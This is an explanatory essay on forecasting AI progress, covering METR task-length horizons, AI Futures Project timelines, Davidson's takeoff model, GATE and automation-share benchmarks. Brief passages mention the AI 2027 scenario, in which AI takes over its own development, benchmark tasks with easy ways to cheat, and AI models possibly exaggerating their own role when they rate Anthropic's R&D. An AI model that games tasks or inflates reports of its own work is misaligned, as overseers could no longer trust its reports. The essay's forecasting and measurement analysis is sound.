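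METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to complete, no model could reach 99%. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure comes from the shape of the formula and is almost no evidence of how the model would do on seven-second tasks.

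### What the number does not mean

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for the task, though people often take them to mean how long a model can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. A model could also work on a task for days and fail, which would not raise its horizon.

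METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who are seeing it for the first time. An engineer who has spent years on a company's software could do similar work there much faster, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

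The time horizon and t-AGI both use human time, but a 1-hour AGI must do well on most cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and legal advice, while a one-hour horizon covers mainly software work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 16-hour horizon on software doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, to use Marcus's example.

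A t-AGI also has to beat most experts, whereas METR only checks whether the model completed the task. Ngo's comparison can therefore include an essay, with a judge deciding whether the person or the AI produced better work by the deadline, while METR needs tasks with a definite pass mark. A model with a one-hour horizon fails about half of the one-hour tasks in METR's suite, so it would be wrong to call it a 1-hour AGI, even for software.

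Internal figures from OpenAI suggest that the measured task length depends heavily on which tasks are used. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of OpenAI's own research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is probably between two and three hours on that work, whereas METR had measured 12 hours on a different set of tasks for a model released in February.

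### From 170 tasks to 228

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. Results published in March 2025 showed the best horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also revised 53 others, changing their definitions, their estimated human times or both. Many of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

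| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks that METR timed people doing | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

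The new suite made recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. The models hadn't changed, but METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

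Both versions of the long-run trend use the same old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest, so their agreement on a doubling time of 196 days is weaker confirmation than it looks. The two estimates since 2023 are also compatible, since their confidence intervals overlap (129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 days on version 1.1). METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024, which is based on the shortest period and the fewest models.

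METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the same original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, while that of OpenAI's o3 went from 94 to 78. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores for only two of the five models it compared, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did slightly better with the old software. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values differ from later ones.

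### Reaching the top of the suite

Adding long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval narrowed from about 2–21 hours to about 3–12 hours. But the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models, have the fewest direct measurements. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

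Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so curves that cross the 50% line at quite different task lengths fit the results almost equally well.

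The lower end of that interval, 5.3 hours, is the same as METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5. METR's intervals show how much a result could change with a completely new set of tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable than those intervals suggest, so the match doesn't mean the two models might be equally good. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody can say by how much, or whether progress sped up in early 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, agrees in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally, but she still thought the result showed that her January forecasts had been much too conservative.

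METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus gives as 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Marcus replied that plenty of tasks would still be too hard if METR demanded 80% or 95% success. That is a good reason to pay more attention to the 80% horizon, which stays within the range of well-measured tasks for longer, though it can't tell us whether the 50% horizon is 16 hours or 60.

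### The November 2026 suite

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

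Adding longer tasks lets a suite measure longer horizons, but timing people on those tasks is slow. One attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full working week, and METR needs successful attempts, preferably several, for a good average. A suite of very long tasks will therefore tend to depend on estimated human times, as most of the long tasks in version 1.1 already did. If experts guess 80 hours for tasks that would really take 40, a model that completes half of them will appear to have an 80-hour horizon instead of a 40-hour one.

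METR's original plot gave a doubling time of about seven months, not the four months Newsroom America reports. Four months is close to the 131 days that version 1.1 gives for the period since 2023. METR's own published doubling times range from 89 to 196 days, so a quoted figure needs its task suite and starting year. A quoted horizon also needs its suite, because GPT-5's horizon rose by 76 minutes when METR changed its tasks in January. Part of any difference between a version 1.1 horizon and one from the November suite could therefore come from the new tasks.

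## Turning a task-length trend into a forecast

To get a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to choose a horizon to start from, a rule for how it will grow, and a horizon that counts as the milestone. If the doubling time stays constant, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

**time until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone horizon / starting horizon)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go.

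### From five hours to a working month

Suppose the milestone is a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. The forecast can start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives it a 50% horizon of 320 minutes.

1. A working month is 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times 320.
2. log₂ 31.3 is 4.97, so the horizon has to double about five times.
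3. At METR's doubling time since 2024, 89 days, that takes 442 days and ends in February 2027.
4. At the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, it takes 651 days and ends in September 2027.
5. At the doubling time since 2019, 196 days, it takes 974 days and ends in July 2028.

The 17 months between the first date and the last come entirely from the choice of which years to fit the trend to.

The next table repeats the calculation starting from later models, counting from 5 February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The last row uses a success threshold of 80% instead of 50%. Its four-hour starting value comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. That row also assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% one.

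| Start | Doublings to 167 hours | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 5.0 | Feb 2027 | Sep 2027 | Jul 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 3.8 | Jan 2027 | Jun 2027 | Feb 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, 16 hours | 3.4 | Jan 2027 | Jun 2027 | Jan 2028 |
| Mythos Preview at 80%, 4 hours | 5.4 | Jul 2027 | Mar 2028 | Feb 2029 |

Starting from a newer model moves the forecast in the last column about six months earlier. It would not have moved if horizons had been doubling every 196 days, so the newer models were ahead of the slowest trend. Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, which delays the milestone by six to 13 months.

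These dates look more precise than they are. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in November 2027 starting from the low end, or in July 2026 starting from the high end. Mythos Preview's true horizon could also be above 16 hours, which would make its dates earlier.

The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days each would move the forecast date by about five months either way. A 10% error in the doubling time would move it by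 only two months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers got the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Will the doubling time stay the same?

The simplest forecast assumes constant exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. Some forecasters instead expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

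Long tasks may have more in common with each other than short ones do. Someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, because planning, record-keeping and noticing mistakes are much the same in both. If that holds for AI, going from one year to two should be easier than going from one hour to two.

The available data can't confirm this, because METR's suite has no tasks that take people a year. Fithian finds that difficulty for AI rises at a nearly constant rate with each doubling of task length, except in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was about 40 minutes. Trends that include those years may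 overstate how fast horizons grow above half an hour.

The other argument is that AI speeds up AI research. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their findings. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

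Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

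There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies began by using little computing power for it, so they could increase the amount many times over at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total. The post predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027 and return the doubling time to about seven months. Growth in total computing power is also limited, because continuing at the current rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

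Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with the part about reinforcement learning. It finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. However, the predicted slowdown had not appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. METR foresaw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

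The effect of the growth rule depends on how far away the milestone is. All the dates below start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, and the 10% is only illustrative.

| Growth rule | Working month | Working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days per doubling throughout | Sep 2027 | Dec 2028 | Jul 2029 |
| 131 days at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | May 2027 | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 |
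| 131 days until the end of 2026, then 196 | Jan 2028 | Dec 2029 | Oct 2030 |

The three rules' dates for when the horizon reaches a working month differ by eight months, and their dates for three working years differ by two and a half years. Under the shrinking rule, the doublings never add up to more than 1,310 days, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. Nobody has to take that literally, but it explains why people who accept superexponential growth care less about the exact milestone. Under this rule, the horizon reaches three working years only three months after it reaches one.

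### The horizon that counts

If growth is constant, raising the task-length threshold from one month to three working years delays the forecast date by 22 months, more than the 17 months between METR's fastest and slowest trends. Picking a threshold turns a graded forecast into a date forecast, but readers who prefer another threshold can use the trend to recalculate the date.

The threshold also has to allow for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Naam compares the two at 80% success. Inside OpenAI, AI could do research tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for faulty tasks and tools. Inside Google, it could do tasks of about nine minutes. METR horizons extrapolated from the models' general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is five doublings, the same number that separates Opus 4.5 from tasks that take a working month. At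 131 days per doubling, it would add 22 months to a forecast.

Growth rates on real work may differ too. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own research would reach one working month around May 2029. This estimate is crude because it rests on only four numbers. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend would imply.

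### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group's forecasting model is the most detailed attempt to turn these trends into dates. Its main milestone has been the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

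The model tracks effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. It estimates how much effective compute it will take to train an automated coder and how soon companies will have that much, given their spending, researchers and the help those researchers get from AI. As AI improves, it gives researchers more help, which speeds up further progress. Each forecaster supplies a range for every uncertain input, and many simulated runs turn those ranges into a probability distribution.

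The first version used METR's horizons to decide when a system would qualify as an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, originally required an 80% horizon of three years. That is far longer than most programming tasks take, but a high requirement allows for real work being harder than the benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April he cut the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

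The cut probably explains only part of that move. Going from three years to one removes 1.58 doublings, or just over six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time of four months, but his date moved by about a year and a half. He had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months, and the model now included newer systems and METR's revised suite. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the update mentions no cut in his required horizon.

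By August the group had lost confidence in horizons as the main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they didn't know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They also thought the disagreement about superexponential growth could produce vastly different dates. They kept horizons as one of three methods but gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

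An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

**5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months**

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The starting uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and starting there would delay the automated coder until spring 2030. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4 in an April survey, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

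The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue reflects work that customers will pay for, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

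Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to each himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favored their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%, mainly to allow for factors nobody had thought of.

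### The November 2026 update

METR's findings at Anthropic changed the group's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) switched to a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that this milestone would be reached before 2029. In November all the forecasters expected it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

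| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

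None of the four simple extrapolations uses METR's task lengths. The earliest date, from the full model, is also the weakest. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from a small set of extreme runs in a model that the group now thinks was wrong, though it had not worked out why.

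The update also depends on METR's central estimate, and METR said the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80% credited to AI, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. A speed-up of 1.24 falls within that range, so it would justify a much smaller change in the forecasts.

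Evidence about AI's research judgment is mixed. Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research decisions that could be checked. But in METR's November tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A company that dismissed its human researchers would need AI that could both make good research decisions and design useful evaluations.

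Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, accepts the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

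## Forecasting the share of human tasks that AI can do

A date for a superhuman AI researcher gives little information about how much other work AI will be able to do by then. Some forecasters instead predict a curve showing the automation share, the fraction of a defined set of human tasks that AI can do, for each year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey provides two points on such a curve, with even odds that AI can do 90% of paid tasks by 2043 and even odds that it can do 99% by 2068. The later date alone doesn't show that most of the change might come 25 years sooner. AI Impacts also collects dates for individual tasks, which a forecaster could combine into a similar curve.

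### What the percentage is a percentage of

An automation share depends on a list of tasks, a weight for each task and a standard for success. Many researchers take their list from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The choice of weights can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a small law firm has three tasks. A clerk paid $25 an hour spends 40 hours a week on data entry, while a lawyer paid $100 an hour spends 30 hours drafting contracts and 10 hours negotiating. AI that can do only the data entry can do:

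- a third of the firm's tasks by count
- half by hours (40 of 80)
- a fifth by pay ($1,000 of $5,000)

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Fixing the year matters because employers will spend less on a task once AI does it cheaply. If the weights were kept up to date, automated tasks would count for less, and the share could stay low however much AI could do. But fixed weights leave out work people invent after 2020.

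The share of tasks AI can do also differs from the share it actually does. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. For AI to be able to automate the task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If the world could run only one copy of a highly capable system, AI could perform many tasks but automate almost none of them.

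Neither condition requires anyone to adopt the system. Regulation could keep capable AI out of hospitals for decades, so its effects would arrive much more slowly than its abilities. The reverse is also possible if firms adopt advanced systems faster than they adopted weak ones. Adoption figures can look like automation shares, but they measure something different. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, but someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts as much as someone who uses it all day at work.

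### Davidson's model

Davidson published his model while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. These tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber working out how to fix a leak. He estimated that automating 20% would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and that the AI of 2023 could automate less than 1%.

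The model makes the share depend on effective compute, which the AI Futures Project's model also tracks. The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Estimate how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ calculations using the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how much it takes for 20% of tasks. He guessed 10³², so the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four factors of ten.
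3. Estimate how fast effective compute will grow. It is the product of spending on the largest training run, calculations per dollar and the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of all three add together.
4. Divide the gap by the speed. At half a factor of ten per year, crossing four takes eight years.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or a factor of 90,000. A comparison with brains suggested a much smaller factor of roughly 100. It assumed that if a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, a brain ten times as large would add about 120. He called that extrapolation heroic, and he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible.

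The full model adds the effect of AI on its own development. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and AI can do still more tasks. Automation also makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for training. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20% of all cognitive work might already do 40% of the work in AI research.

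| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four-step calculation | 8 |
| Full model, without help from AI | about 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | about 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | about 3 |

The median is lower than the best-guess run partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, if AGI needs little compute, the gap below it can't be enormous. The results still vary widely, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5.

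Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, and his median gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI was three years, which puts the 20% mark at about 2040. The share of tasks AI can do would therefore look nearly flat for years and then rise steeply. He left out shortages of training data and delays in deployment. He then adjusted for such omissions by judgment, keeping the three-year median but widening the range to between about four months and 20 years.

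### How the remaining tasks limit output

Automating half of all tasks doesn't simply double output. The effect depends on how much people can produce on the tasks that AI can't do, and on how badly the economy needs those tasks. Davidson adapted a standard formula from growth economics, which in simple form is:

**Y = [x × a^ρ + (1 − x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

- Y is total output, compared with output before automation.
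- x is the share of tasks that AI has automated.
- a is AI's output on each automated task, compared with what people used to produce.
- h is people's output on each remaining task, compared with what they used to produce.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A negative value means that the tasks need each other. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which he based on weak evidence.

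Suppose AI automates half the tasks and produces ten times as much on each as people did. The displaced workers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice the labour and h is 2:

**Y = [0.5 × 10^(−0.5) + 0.5 × 2^(−0.5)]^(−2) = [0.158 + 0.354]^(−2) = 3.8**

Output rises 3.8-fold, much less than tenfold. The table also covers the case where displaced workers can't change jobs, so h stays at 1.

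| AI's output on each automated task | Total output if workers move | Total output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old level | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| unlimited | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Even unlimited AI labour on half the tasks can't raise output more than eightfold. If workers can move to the tasks AI hasn't automated, the limit is 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks automated. That is about 2 when AI has automated 20% of tasks and 64 when it has automated 75%, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share suggests. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the limit falls to 1/(1 − x), or a doubling when AI has automated half the tasks. Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law.

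These figures leave out machines and buildings, which cognitive work cannot replace. When Davidson included them, he guessed that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold until people built more equipment. He guessed that it would speed up computer hardware research about 100-fold, because he expected equipment to limit that research much less.

Human code review became a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A forecast based only on the share of code AI writes would overestimate how much faster the company produces finished software.

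### What GATE changes

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's approach but changes how investment works. Davidson set the growth of research budgets by hand, with a jump once AI could automate 6% of tasks. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research and other equipment to make people as well off as possible over time. More automation raises output, which can pay for more chips, which allow more automation. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch, thought its main strength was how it handles this loop, particularly the reinvestment of AI income in chip factories.

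GATE's curve has a simple formula. Below a certain amount of effective compute, the share stays at its starting value, f₀. Above that amount it rises as follows, until it reaches 100%:

**share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + g) / g**

Here C is the effective compute available, T is the amount that would automate everything, and g is the gap in factors of ten. With Davidson's 10³⁶ for T, a gap of four and an illustrative starting share of 10%, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 22.5 percentage points. The share is 55% at 10³⁴ and 77.5% at 10³⁵. If effective compute grew at a constant exponential rate, the share would rise by the same number of points every year, so it would accelerate only if that growth rate increased.

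The planner also chooses between training a better model and running more copies of the current one. Using more computing power per task lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one, but raises the cost of each task. Building faster costs more, so the planner can't build a decade's worth of factories in a year. Users can choose whether displaced workers move freely to other tasks or never find other work, the two cases in the last table.

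Epoch acknowledges that such a well-informed planner would probably invest more than real companies, because companies don't receive all the benefits of their research. One optional setting therefore lowers the return on research. Another makes the planner unsure how much compute automation requires, and some of the curves the planner considers plausible level off below 100%.

GATE still assumes a fixed list of tasks and doesn't separate manual work from cognitive work. It also leaves out any effect of AI on science outside computing, which could make its growth forecasts too low. Epoch designed it for comparing scenarios, so its results depend on the T and g that each user enters, and the evidence for those values is no better than it was in 2023.

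### Four attempts to measure the share

Davidson admitted that nobody could straightforwardly measure the quantities in his model. Since then, several groups have taken narrower sets of tasks and measured what share of them AI can do.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average and results in a product such as a report, spreadsheet or design. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the comparison was not fully blind.

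Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's older GPT-4o did so 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time.

These percentages measure how often AI's work wins or ties against an expert's, not the share of tasks AI could automate. An AI that matched experts on every task would score only somewhat more than half, because two equally good professionals would each lose some of the comparisons. Work that loses to an expert's may also still be good enough to use.

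The score also depends on how much effort a model puts into each task. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points just by telling it to check its work carefully. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs an adapted version that compares models with one another. GPT-6 Astra took about half as many steps per task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about 45 points lower. On the usual scale, that gap means Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons with Astra's.

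*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Unlike in GDPval, a second competent professional should pass nearly every time.

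The best system completed 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The researchers score systems on 230 private projects, so the best result rose from about six projects to about 37. With so few projects, the 16.1% has a margin of error of about five points either way from chance alone.

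The index counts every project equally. The median price was $200 but the average was $633, because a few projects cost far more than the rest. An agent that completed the cheaper half of the projects would score 50% by count but earn at most about a sixth of the money. Mazeika and colleagues report the dollars earned as a separate measure, which is closer to Davidson's weighting by pay.

**MIT's worker evaluations.** For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. AI mostly improved across many tasks at once (a "rising tide") rather than suddenly mastering small groups of tasks (a "crashing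 wave"), which supports the gradual curve that Davidson and GATE assume. However, the study covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it can't show whether progress is equally smooth on the rest.

**Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervise even the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they exaggerate Claude's role, the reported share is too high, and if the amount of exaggeration changes between model versions, the trend is distorted too.

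For the wider economy, Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) estimates the share of each occupation that Claude could do. Anthropic had Claude analyse anonymised conversations from November 2025 to estimate how often it succeeded at users' tasks, then gave more weight to tasks that matter more in the job. Data entry keyers and database architects had some of the highest shares. The measure reflects adoption as well as ability, because a task that nobody brings to Claude adds nothing to the total, even if Claude could do it well.

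### Why the shares are so far apart

| Measure | Typical human time | Who judges | Standard | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT evaluations | about 1.5 hours | experienced workers | minimally sufficient | about 60% (2024) | over 70% (2025) |
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | professionals in the same field | equals or beats an expert's work | 47.6% (2025) | about 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | median 11.5 hours | trained evaluators | a client would accept it, and it is as good as a professional's | 2.5% (Oct 2025) | 16.1% (Jul 2026) |
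| Anthropic's R&D index | varies | Anthropic's models | Claude leads the work | under 1% (Feb 2026) | 26% (Aug 2026) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other, yet their best scores were 47.6% and 2.5%. The Remote Labor Index's longer projects explain little of this gap. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length cut Claude Opus 4.5's odds of success by a third. Applying that rate to GDPval's 47.6% gives about 40% at 11.5 hours and about 28% at 28.9 hours, the average project length in the Remote Labor Index.

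The type of work probably matters more. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound, while earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where AI was already fairly good. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. A freelance project can also fail because of one serious flaw. For example, a client might reject an animation with excellent drawing because the soundtrack is missing.

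GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, because they were choosing between two pieces of work that might both be good, and they could disagree about style. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. At first nearly all the AI's work was bad enough to fail, which makes agreement easier, so agreement may drop as AI improves.

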